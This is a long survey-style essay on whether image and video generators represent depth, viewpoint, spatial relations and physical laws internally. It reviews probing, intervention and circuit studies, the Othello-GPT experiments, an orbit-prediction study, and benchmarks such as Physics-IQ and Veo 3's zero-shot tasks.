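A smaller demonstration by Chen and colleagues addresses distance more directly. They copied the depth of an object to another part of the scene, and a second object appeared there. When they increased the new object's distance, it moved back, sometimes with a blur like that of an unfocused background. In one example it also became smaller, but that proves little because they had already shrunk its outline by hand to fit the perspective. They made these examples individually and didn't score them, so the evidence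 that the network uses distance is weaker than the evidence that it uses position.

### A camera that circles two spheres

Distance and viewpoint correlate with many simpler features of a picture, such as the sizes of objects and the shapes of their shadows. A probe that detects only those features can therefore appear to have found a three-dimensional representation. Ding's *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish a three-dimensional representation from these simpler features.

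Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor and moved the camera around them. The rendering program adjusted each view so that the centres of both spheres stayed at the same two pixels. The camera's direction therefore could not be inferred from the spheres' positions in the picture, only from perspective, shading and shadows. Ding knew the true direction from having made the scenes, so the labels did not have to come from another model.

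Ding trained the probes on one range of camera positions and tested them inside and outside that range. Ding also compared them with a small network that received only direct measurements of the spheres and their shadows. The table shows the average error in degrees, which would be 90 for guessing.

| Source of the reading | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α, an image generator | 4.5 | 6.5 |
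| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measurements of spheres and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Inside the range, a few measurements of size and shadow predicted the direction as well as the generators' activity did, so an ordinary probing experiment could not have told them apart. Outside it, the measurements became nearly useless, while the probes on two of these generators stayed accurate. The activity of those two generators evidently contains the direction in a more general form than the measurements do. This isn't specific to image generators, since four networks that recognise or match images but don't work as text-to-image generators did about as well as PixArt-α.

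The result also depends on the model and the objects in the scene. When Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects, the error outside the range rose to 94.4 degrees for PixArt-α, which is worse than guessing, but only to 14.4 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ding cautions that the probes may rely on visual cues that vary with direction in the same way in every scene, rather than on an abstract angle.

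Ding removed the part of PixArt-α's activity that carried the direction of the view, and the error of a probe on the next layer rose from 6.7 to 36.6 degrees. Removing other parts of similar or greater weight had little effect, so later layers seem to get much of their information about the direction from this part. But when Ding overwrote this part during generation to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees, the view moved by 7 degrees at most. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed instead.

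Ding also changed the noisy picture itself until the probe's output matched the new direction. This mainly recoloured the spheres and left the camera where it was. The probe read only the cells at the spheres, about 5% of the picture, and repainting them was the easiest way to alter its output. The view also depends on the floor, shadows and background, which the probe didn't cover. So the failure shows that this particular code doesn't control the view, but it doesn't rule out another representation in the network that does. Chen and colleagues may have had more success partly because they changed activity across the whole picture.

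This difference between reading and control affects how to interpret other probing studies. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) applies probes to video generators and defines "3D awareness" as how well a probe can recover a scene's structure and the camera's movement. By a similar definition, PixArt-α counts as aware of the direction from which the camera views two spheres, even though nobody has managed to turn the camera by changing what the probe reads.

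### Asking a generator to draw the distances

Researchers can also have a generator draw what it has learned about a scene. Gabeur, Long and colleagues did this with Google's Nano Banana Pro in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026). They continued training it on its usual material, mixed in a small share of new tasks, and called the result Vision Banana.

In one task, the model receives a photograph and an instruction to colour the skateboard pure yellow, and a simple program reads the skateboard's outline from the yellow pixels. In another, the model recolours a photograph so that each colour stands for a distance, and a program converts the colours into metres. For a photograph that one of the researchers took with a phone at the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto, the model put one spot at 13.71 metres, compared with 12.87 metres on Google Maps.

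Vision Banana matched or beat specialist systems on several standard tests. In the Cityscapes test, a model divides street photographs into 19 categories, such as road and person, and is scored on how well its areas overlap with the correct areas. The depth tests measure the share of pixels whose estimated distance is close to the true distance.

| Test | Vision Banana | Specialist system |
|---|---|---|
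| Street scenes (Cityscapes, out of 100) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Depth, average of four collections (out of 1) | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Depth, driving scenes (nuScenes, out of 1) | 0.643 | 0.840 (UniK3D) |
| Separate outlines for each object (SA-Co/Gold, out of 100) | 47.5 | 54.1 (SAM 3) |

The comparison is fairer on some datasets than on others. SAM 3 was trained on data from SA-Co and Vision Banana was not, though Vision Banana's results relied on a Gemini model used to check first whether the object was in the picture. On Cityscapes, a system trained on that dataset scored 84.2.

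Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the internal representations for these tasks and that the extra training only "unlocked" them. Two facts favor this explanation over the alternative that the extra training taught the model to estimate depth. All the new depth examples came from rendering software, yet the model did well on real photographs, so it probably learned what real scenes look like in its original training. It also remained about as good at making pictures as before. Human judges preferred its images to those of the original model 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time.

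But the paper describes the share of new material only as "very low", and a very low share of what a company like Google uses for training could still be many examples. Training the same network from scratch on the new tasks alone would be a better check, but the main experiments don't include it. Even if that network did badly, the original training might have supplied general visual skills that make depth quick to learn, rather than a representation of depth. The probing studies are less open to this objection, because they leave the generator unchanged and add only a very simple reader.

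Vision Banana shows that a generator can learn to report the distances in a photograph it is given, but not that the generator works out distances when it draws a scene of its own. The interventions by Chen and colleagues remain the more direct evidence for that.

### Kitchens with two vanishing points

Generated images often have errors in perspective and shadows that would not occur if the generator contained a complete three-dimensional scene and rendered it as animation software does. In a photograph, the edges of a tiled floor that run away from the viewer all point to one spot, the vanishing point, and so do the edges of any counter that runs parallel to them. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) examined 25 kitchens generated by DALL·E 2 and found that the perspective was right within each surface but inconsistent between the two. In every kitchen, the lines of the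 floor tiles met within a few pixels of where they should, but the lines of the counter met somewhere else.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues looked for such errors on a large scale in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023). They used captioning models to help caption real photographs of rooms and streets, and had four generators make pictures from the same captions. They then trained three classifiers to tell the generated pictures from the real ones. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the third only a map of how each part of the picture lies relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

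Generated pictures often also have telltale textures or colours. To exclude these, Sarkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and kept the pictures on which it failed. They report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random real one. On indoor pictures, the ordinary classifier scored 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while the classifier given only lines scored 0.82. Across all the main tests, the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. These classifiers were trained on pictures from a single generator, Kandinsky, but also worked on pictures from DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

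However, a classifier can recognize generated pictures without finding any mistakes in them. Generated rooms might contain fewer straight lines than real ones, or different furniture. Sarkar and colleagues found that such statistics alone identify generated pictures better than chance, though less well than their classifiers. They also found that many of the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifiers contained real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources. So the classifiers' scores probably reflect both wrong geometry and unusual but possible scenes.

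Sarkar and colleagues knew of Chen and colleagues' study and didn't dispute it. They argue that generators "cannot fully translate" whatever they represent internally into accurate pictures, because correct shadows and perspective require precise coordination between distant parts of an image. They suspect that more data won't solve this and that generators need a new design.

Vanishing points are a problem for the argument from economy, which holds that training favours short rules. The rule that parallel lines meet at a single point is very short, and street scenes and interiors illustrate it constantly, so a generator should have learned it thoroughly. A defender can reply that a rule that is short in English may be long for a network that has to compute it with weighted averages over thousands of cells. That is a fair reply, but if it is right, we can't predict from a rule's simplicity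 in English whether a network will learn it.

The errors have become harder to spot but haven't disappeared. *ControlVP* (2025) shows that parallel edges of buildings still converge at different points in images from several generators, and offers users a tool to correct these errors by hand. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), researchers found violations of physics in only 9.17% of the images they examined, but anatomical faults in 51.4%. They judged by eye, though, and a counter angled a few degrees wrong is much easier to miss than a hand with six fingers.

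Correct perspective is an imperfect guide to whether an image's maker represents the scene internally. A camera gets every vanishing point right without any internal representation. Many medieval painters drew tables and floors in inconsistent perspective, though they knew which saint was standing in front of which pillar. The kitchens are therefore evidence against a complete internal scene that the network renders exactly, but not against a rough representation of what is where and how far away.

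### A missing shadow

A recent test of shadows gives better results. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed the shadow of one object from each of 458 real photographs. They then had image generators add a shadow without specifying its direction. The only clues were in the rest of the photograph, such as other shadows, the sky and the shading of the object.

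A vision-language model judged whether the new shadow fell to the left, to the right or towards the viewer, and Morita and colleagues compared its answer with the original shadow. Guessing would give 33%. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 79.7%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image 79.0%, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 73.4% and OmniGen2 61.0%. People who looked at FLUX.1 Kontext's pictures found the shadow in the correct direction in 85.9% of the scenes, so some of the errors were the vision-language model's.

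Models that answer in words did much worse on the same photographs. When Morita and colleagues asked them where the missing shadow would fall, the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 50.8% and most of the others were close to chance, while people scored 85.7%. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help. Morita and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because a network must place shadows to match the light when it reconstructs photographs but can mostly ignore them when it only writes about photographs.

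This is good evidence that the generators relate a shadow to the rest of the scene, but weaker evidence that they represent a light source, because a network could copy the right direction from the other shadows in the photograph. The measure is also coarse, as Morita and colleagues acknowledge, since it distinguishes only three directions. A shadow that correctly falls to the left can still be too long or the wrong shape.

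A glass ball on a table is harder to fake than a shadow because it bends the view of whatever is behind it and reflects things that may lie outside the picture. According to *Refracting Reality* (2025), image generators produce convincing shadows and perspective but only imitate refraction with a little local warping. The paper's method corrects this by calculating the path of the light with a three-dimensional model of the object. It also has the generator make a second picture, a panorama of the surroundings from the position of the glass, because the first picture contains only what the viewer can see.

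## How a generator turns a relation word into positions

A probe can detect the layout of a scene in a network's activity, but it doesn't show how a word in the prompt produced that layout. Researchers have traced that process most fully in networks small enough to analyse part by part. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in a requested arrangement, then searched the models for the parts that produce the arrangement.

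Each of the 10,000 training pictures shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions follow the pattern "red square is above blue circle", with eight directions, several wordings for each, and the colour words left out at random. A simple program scored the results on whether they had the right colours, the right shapes, the right colour on each shape (called binding), and the right arrangement.

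The networks differed mainly in their text encoders. One used T5, a large pretrained language model that mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's embedding. Another received a fixed random code for each word, plus a code for the word's place in the prompt. The random code for "above" has no information about the word's meaning or the words around it, so this network had to learn everything about "above" from the pictures.

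Wang and colleagues also trained a network on random codes without word order. It can't distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square", which makes it a keyword matcher of the kind Marcus suspected. It drew the right shapes in 86% of its pictures, but also matched the colors to the shapes in only 42%, and also got the arrangement right in only 21%. Each drop by half is about what random guessing would produce. The T5 network and the one with ordered random codes both scored above 80% on arrangement, so they must have been doing something other than keyword matching.

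### A gradient over the canvas

Each layer of such a network runs attention several times in parallel, with different queries and keys, and each of these parallel copies is a head. The largest networks had 144 heads. In the one with ordered random codes, a single head in layer 2 did most of the work of connecting the relation word to the first object in the prompt. It scores every cell of the grid like this:

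score = (Q p) · (K r)

Here p is the code for the cell's position, and r is the code for the relation word after some processing. Q and K are tables of learned numbers that turn them into a query and a key, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For "above", the score is highest at the top of the canvas and falls smoothly towards the bottom. The map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right", so the network doesn't need a separate solution for each diagonal. The formula doesn't depend on the picture, and the head is active from the first step, when the canvas is pure noise.

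The head then adds a signal to the cells that scored highly, which tags them as the place for the first object. A few steps later, a head in layer 4 uses this tag to connect those cells to the word for the first object's shape, such as "square", and the network draws that shape there.

Interventions support this account. Removing the layer 2 head's link to the relation words cut accuracy on arrangement from 67% to 33%, while removing other heads made little difference. Guessing among eight directions would give about 12%, so the network must also get information about the arrangement elsewhere, perhaps from the few heads that link the relation word to the second object. Removing the layer 4 head's link to the object words lowered accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. Wang and colleagues also gave the layer 4 head only position codes and the layer 2 head's output. With these inputs, it connected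 the tagged cells to "square", but it showed no clear pattern without the tag.

Wang and colleagues compare the gradient to the chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo. The gradient gives the network a crude plan before any of the image is visible. The tag also counts as an internal representation, but it represents only a position on a flat canvas, and "riding" means more than being above something.

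### Two networks with the same score

The T5 network works differently. Hiding the relation word from it had little effect, but hiding the last shape word lowered its accuracy on shapes, binding and arrangement by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the embedding of that last word, and the image network got the relation from there.

To test this, Wang and colleagues estimated what each relation contributes to the embedding. They then took the embedding of "square" in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", subtracted the contribution of "lower left" and added three times that of "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

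The two networks scored about the same on prompts in the training format. Their scores differed when Wang and colleagues inserted "the" before the second object, a wording that never appeared in the training captions. The table gives the share of pictures with the right arrangement for each network, including one that used CLIP as its text encoder.

| Text encoder | "red square is above blue circle" | "red square is above the blue circle" |
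|---|---|---|
| Random codes with word order | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Random codes without word order | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The T5 network still drew the right shapes in the right colours, but often in the wrong places. Averaged over all prompts, the first object was about 34 pixels too far left in a 128-pixel-wide picture. The extra word changes T5's embedding of the last shape word, and part of that change happens to affect the image network as a relation word would.

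So a robust mechanism and a brittle one can produce the same score on a benchmark whose prompts all follow one format. This matters for the dispute about the horse and the astronaut, where both sides argued mostly from finished pictures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the brittleness to the T5 network's reliance on one word for both the object and the relation. Their CLIP network is evidence against this explanation, because it also gets the relation mainly from the last shape word, yet adding "the" did not harm its performance. The brittleness seems to depend on how much an extra word changes that shape word's embedding, and in which direction. Training captions with more varied grammar might also have fixed the problem in the T5 network.

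### Colour first, arrangement last

Every network that learned the task learned colour first, then shape, then binding, then arrangement. This order comes partly from the scoring, since the program can't count an arrangement as correct until it finds the right objects. T5 made learning faster and brought the stages closer together.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, had already studied how such skills combine. They trained networks to draw a single shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, but withheld four of the eight combinations from training. The networks first learned the withheld combinations that differed from a training example in only one property. They learned to draw the small blue triangle later and rather suddenly; it differed from every training example in at least two properties.

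Their explanation is that a combination requires all its component skills at once, so the chances multiply. If a network has a chance p of acquiring each skill at every time step and never loses one, its chance of having all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the chance of having one particular skill rises from 41% after 5 steps to 88% after 20, while the chance of having all three rises from 7% to 68%. The ability to combine them can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though each skill improved steadily.

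In this experiment colour came last, not first, apparently because most of the training pictures were red. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that networks learn a property faster when it makes a bigger difference to the pixels. For example, they learned colour faster when the contrast between red and blue was stronger. The order Wang and colleagues found is therefore not a general law, though something similar occurs in larger models. Park and colleagues cite a large generator that, as its developers scaled it up, could depict first the astronaut, then the horse, and finally the riding.

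Arrangement also seems to be the hardest thing to carry over to new combinations. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports experiments in which Jeong, Uselis and colleagues trained networks on computer-made scenes and withheld more and more combinations of familiar elements. New pairings of familiar colours and objects were easiest, new combinations of colour and number were harder, and new combinations of colour and position were hardest. Performance collapsed as the number of withheld combinations grew. Wang and colleagues' networks hardly faced this problem, because 10,000 pictures almost certainly covered every pair of shapes in every direction.

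### Abilities that a plain prompt doesn't reach

Park and colleagues also found that a network can have an ability before an ordinary prompt elicits it. They trained networks on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With an ordinary prompt, some networks succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others kept failing. But from about 6,000 steps on, all the networks produced small blue circles if the researchers either strengthened the network's internal representation of blue or asked for an exaggerated blue.

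These methods failed earlier in training, so they can't be supplying the answer by themselves. Park and colleagues conclude that the network first learns to vary colour and size independently and only later learns to connect the request to that ability. They got a similar result with photographs of faces. A network trained without pictures of women in hats didn't produce one on request even after 2 million steps, but did when they changed its internal activity.

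This fits Marcus's example of Imagen, which may have been able to draw the horse on the astronaut without connecting the plain phrase to that image. But Park and colleagues studied single objects, and they acknowledge that real concepts are often relational.

A study of full-size generators comes closer to Marcus's case. Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, trained a small classifier to infer how two objects are arranged from a generator's attention maps. During the first half of the denoising steps, they adjusted the noisy picture to move the classifier's output towards the requested relation. This raised FLUX.1-dev's success rate on GenEval's position prompts from 20% to 61% without changing the generator's weights. So FLUX.1-dev can draw many arrangements that it misses when given the prompt without steering.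 But the steering program had already read the relation from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the generator reads it.

An early version of the classifier wrongly predicted "above" when the prompt said "above" but the picture showed the dog to the left of the cat. It had picked up traces of the relation word in the attention maps for "dog" and "cat". This is consistent with text encoders spreading a relation over the words for the objects, as T5 did in Wang and colleagues' network.

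### The search in larger models

Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator, but the evidence is weak. The model's accuracy was more than trivial for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the information about position was in the relation word and some was in the nouns. Wang and colleagues found three heads that appeared to produce suitable gradients, but they identified them from their weights and don't report removing them.

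They suggest that the text encoder may be the main obstacle to correct arrangements in practice. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that CLIP's summary of a caption keeps 87% of the signal about colour but only 15% of that about spatial relations. The relation can still be read from CLIP's output for the relation words themselves, so the loss matters most for a generator that relies on the summary.

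Spingarn and colleagues' results with stripped embeddings are harder to reconcile with this suggestion. Stripping removes any relation the encoder has mixed into a noun, yet FLUX.1's score on GenEval's position prompts rose from 31.6 to 36.3 out of 100. FLUX.2's score fell, but only from 62.4 to 55.8. In this respect, the two generators are more like the network with random codes than the one with T5.

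*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies FLUX.1, which processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained extra networks to break its activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable. In the text stream they found one feature for "left" and one for "right", which respond to those words whichever object they apply to. When they weakened the "left" feature and strengthened the "right" one in prompts that put a red object on the left, the object appeared in the right half of 85% of the pictures. The opposite change kept the composition the same in 97.5%. Changes three times as strong ruined most of the pictures.

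FLUX.1 uses these features to place objects, but Mazur and colleagues found no clear features for position in the image stream. We don't yet know what serves the function of the gradient and the tag in a model of this size, and it may be somewhere unexpected. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), some large generators keep track of what an object is through the fixed text that a language model wraps around every prompt, even though that text initially carries little information about the particular prompt.

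Mazur and colleagues also found cases where FLUX.1 encodes an instruction but the picture doesn't reflect it. For "a room without a cat", features for emptiness were active in the text stream, yet the cat was missing from only 8.75% of the pictures. Strengthening those features raised this to just 12.5%. When they weakened the features for the cat instead, it disappeared from all 80 pictures.

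## What a world model is, and whether generators have one

The depths, outlines and positions that researchers have found inside image generators describe a scene at a single moment. People who say a generator has a "world model" often mean something more ambitious. In AI research, the term has long referred to part of a system that learns to act, such as a program that plays a video game. That part predicts how the game will respond to each move, so the program can practise on its own predictions before it plays. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that such systems typically keep an explicit record of the game's state, and that video generators work very differently. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a still more demanding definition, in which a physical world model is an engine that simulates the world "according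 to intrinsic physical laws".

### A map, a simulator and a law

These uses conflate three things a generator might have. A map of the current scene is a pattern of activity that tracks what is where. A simulator takes such a map and predicts the scene a moment later. Knowledge of a law is more general, such as knowing that a moving body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, use two formulas to say what makes a video physically coherent, and the formulas also help to keep the map, the simulator and the law apart:

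z(t+1) = z(t) + δ · F(z(t))

picture(t) = R(z(t))

Here z(t) is the state of the scene at frame t, such as the position and speed of every object. δ is the time between frames, F is the rule by which the state changes, and R draws the state as a picture. A generator with a map has something that corresponds to z. If it also has a simulator, something in it computes F, at least for the kinds of scene it was trained on. A generator that has learned the law has an F that works for any z, including speeds and sizes absent from its training videos.

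Suppose a video with 25 frames per second shows a ball rolling at 20 centimetres per second towards a screen 60 centimetres wide. The ball moves 0.8 centimetres per frame, so it should disappear behind the screen and come out at the other edge 75 frames later.

A generator with no map might still correctly show a ball passing behind an object and coming out again, because its training videos include many such scenes. But nothing would ensure that the ball coming out matched the one that went in, so it might come out late, or larger, or in another colour. In a generator with a map, a probe could find the ball's position even in frames where the ball is hidden. In a generator with a simulator, that internal position would advance by 0.8 centimetres per frame, and if a researcher edited it to be 20 centimetres further forward, the ball would come out one second early. A generator that had learned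 the law would also get the timing right for a ball ten times as fast as any in its training videos.

Probes and interventions can show that a network has an internal map, but if it continues a video correctly, that is only weak evidence that it has a simulator, unless the event is unusual. To show that a network has learned a law, researchers have to test it outside the range of its training data or on a new task that depends on the same law.

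### The Othello experiment

The best-known evidence for a map comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a disc therefore depends on much of the game so far.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of moves such as C4 or E3. The training data included no board or rules, and the moves were 60 arbitrary symbols with nothing to indicate that C4 lies next to B4. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't be the whole explanation, because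 a network trained without the games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary test games.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. A more powerful probe can work out some of the answer itself, but it evidently couldn't do so from the untrained network's activity. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

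To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), where the network could not have been reproducing a game from its training.

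This is about as clear as evidence for a map can be, and it came from a network trained only to predict the next item in a list. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. An image generator's training task is similarly narrow, so the result makes it more plausible that this task can also produce a map. But Othello has only 64 squares and the list of moves determines the board completely, whereas a photograph leaves out much of the scene.

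### The objection that the network follows local rules

The main criticism is that the board inside Othello-GPT may come from many local rules rather than anything like the rules of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these local rules. If someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This is wrong if one of those discs belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct it. In just three of the layers, the researchers found individual neurons that almost perfectly detected about 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps because corner squares are hardly ever legal early on.

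Readers of the post replied that a good algorithm might look the same from inside. The obvious way to work out the board is to replay up to 60 moves in order, but a network with eight layers can't take 60 steps one after another, so it has to do many small checks at once. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs as a long series of local checks.

I think the reply successfully defends the map, since the interventions show that the network uses a board, however it computes it. The criticism still matters for unusual positions, where rules that are only mostly right are likely to fail. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low but rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. It also describes an earlier study of a version trained on real championship games, which would predict a move after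 one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of that version's moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The version trained on random games didn't have this weakness, so the quality of a map seems to depend a good deal on how varied the training data are.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths very accurately because he had found that they are ellipses, but he could not explain why they have that shape. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses, and it also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only the paths, as Kepler had, or also the law that explains them, as Newton had.

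They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already worked with this law should need few examples to learn the new task. Its forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues also searched for the formula that best described its answers, on five different samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't even depend on the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds yielded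 Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair because only the comparison model was told the masses, and a planet's orbit reveals hardly anything about its own mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path. But a network that had learned the rest of the law should still have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance. The test also measures what a network learns easily, not everything it represents. Even so, it shows that nearly perfect prediction is compatible with having no general law.

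In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello and trained them further to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the networks seemed to recover just "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This fits the findings of Li and colleagues better than it may seem, since an error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square per board. Training a network to predict moves does nothing to make it accurate about a disc that affects none of them. By the same reasoning, a video generator would track whatever changes the pixels, but probably not an object's weight when it makes no visible difference.

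### Filming a duck among the dominoes

Video generators are a better test of these ideas than image generators, because a video has to show what happens next. In *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), Robert Geirhos expects that generating scenes will force a network to learn a lot about the world. A network can recognise cows just by detecting grass, but to generate the scene it must get the cow, the grass, the lighting and the shadows right.

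*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out two replies from sceptics alongside the optimistic view. The first is that a network can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns from its many training examples. The second is that a network learns only by observation. A child can push a toy and see what happens, but a network that never intervenes has great difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations.

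To test the generators, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as a chain of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each event twice with three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator received either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a description that did not reveal the outcome, and had to produce the remaining five seconds. The score, called Physics-IQ, combines measures of where, when and how much things moved with a measure of how far the pixels differed from the real film. Two films of the same event never match exactly, so the researchers set 100 as the score one real film gets when compared with the other.

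They also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can process video, pairs of real and generated films and asked it to pick out the generated one. A success rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The table shows both results for four of the eight generators tested.

| Generator | Physics-IQ (out of 100) | Generated film identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (given several frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
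| Lumiere (given several frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora made by far the most convincing films and got the lowest score for physics. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the eight generators, but a sample that small can't rule one out. Sora also lost points because it often cut to another camera angle, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics error. But the gap between 29.5 and 100 is too large for camera cuts to explain. In some failures, the generator seems to have reverted to a more familiar scene. Given a film of a red pool table, Lumiere immediately turned the table green.

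In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark, found flaws and revised 57.6% of its samples. The revisions noticeably changed the ranking of the six generators they compared, so small differences between generators' scores on the original test mean little.

### A slow ball that speeds up

Physics-IQ can't show whether a generator has learned a law, because nobody knows what videos commercial generators were trained on. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own generators from scratch on simple animations. In the simplest, a coloured ball crosses the picture at constant speed. The network gets three frames, enough to work out the speed, and has to continue the video.

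For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest of the main networks had an average error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos, close to the 0.010 error that the method of measuring speeds has even on perfect videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, and neither more videos nor larger networks reliably reduced this error.

The mistakes suggest how the networks work. Kang and colleagues trained one network only on slow and fast balls. When they showed it a ball at medium speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until it resembled a training video. Another network learned from red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, it turned the square into a ball immediately after the three frames, in all 1,400 such tests. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based" because the network imitates the closest training example. The ideal diffusion formula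 similarly pulls a noisy picture towards the nearest training picture, but these networks imitate one feature at a time, and colour counts for more than size, speed or shape.

The rule that a ball keeps its speed is one of the simplest in physics, and these networks saw it in up to 3 million examples. If training favoured the simplest solution, as believers in an internal three-dimensional scene suppose, the networks should have found this rule. In the screen example, such a network could show an ordinary ball emerging on time but a medium-speed ball emerging at the wrong moment.

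The networks did much better at combining familiar things. In a harder set of animations, four of eight kinds of object fall and collide, which allows 70 combinations. When the networks had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of their videos of unfamiliar combinations physically implausible. When the networks had trained on 60, with ten times as many videos in all, people judged 10% implausible. The networks also handled speeds missing from the training data when the gap was narrow. A generator trained on highly varied video may therefore seldom meet a situation outside its range, and may do well in practice without learning any general law. Kang and colleagues' results come from small networks and don't show whether much larger ones trained on real video also learn something more general.

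### What Veo 3 could do without training

The most favorable evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved a task the model had not been trained for. They tried 62 tasks with 12 videos each, and measured performance on seven tasks more carefully. Veo 3 could show which objects float and how air resistance affects falling objects, and it could keep the rest of a scene consistent while the camera zoomed in and back out.

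In one measured task, a red circle had to move through a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. In 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. To do this, a generator has to keep the walls in place and move the circle only where it can go, which is at least some of what a simulator does. But someone has to pick out the successful attempt from the ten. Veo 3 also did worse than chance at completing patterns by reflecting or rotating a shape, and it failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door.

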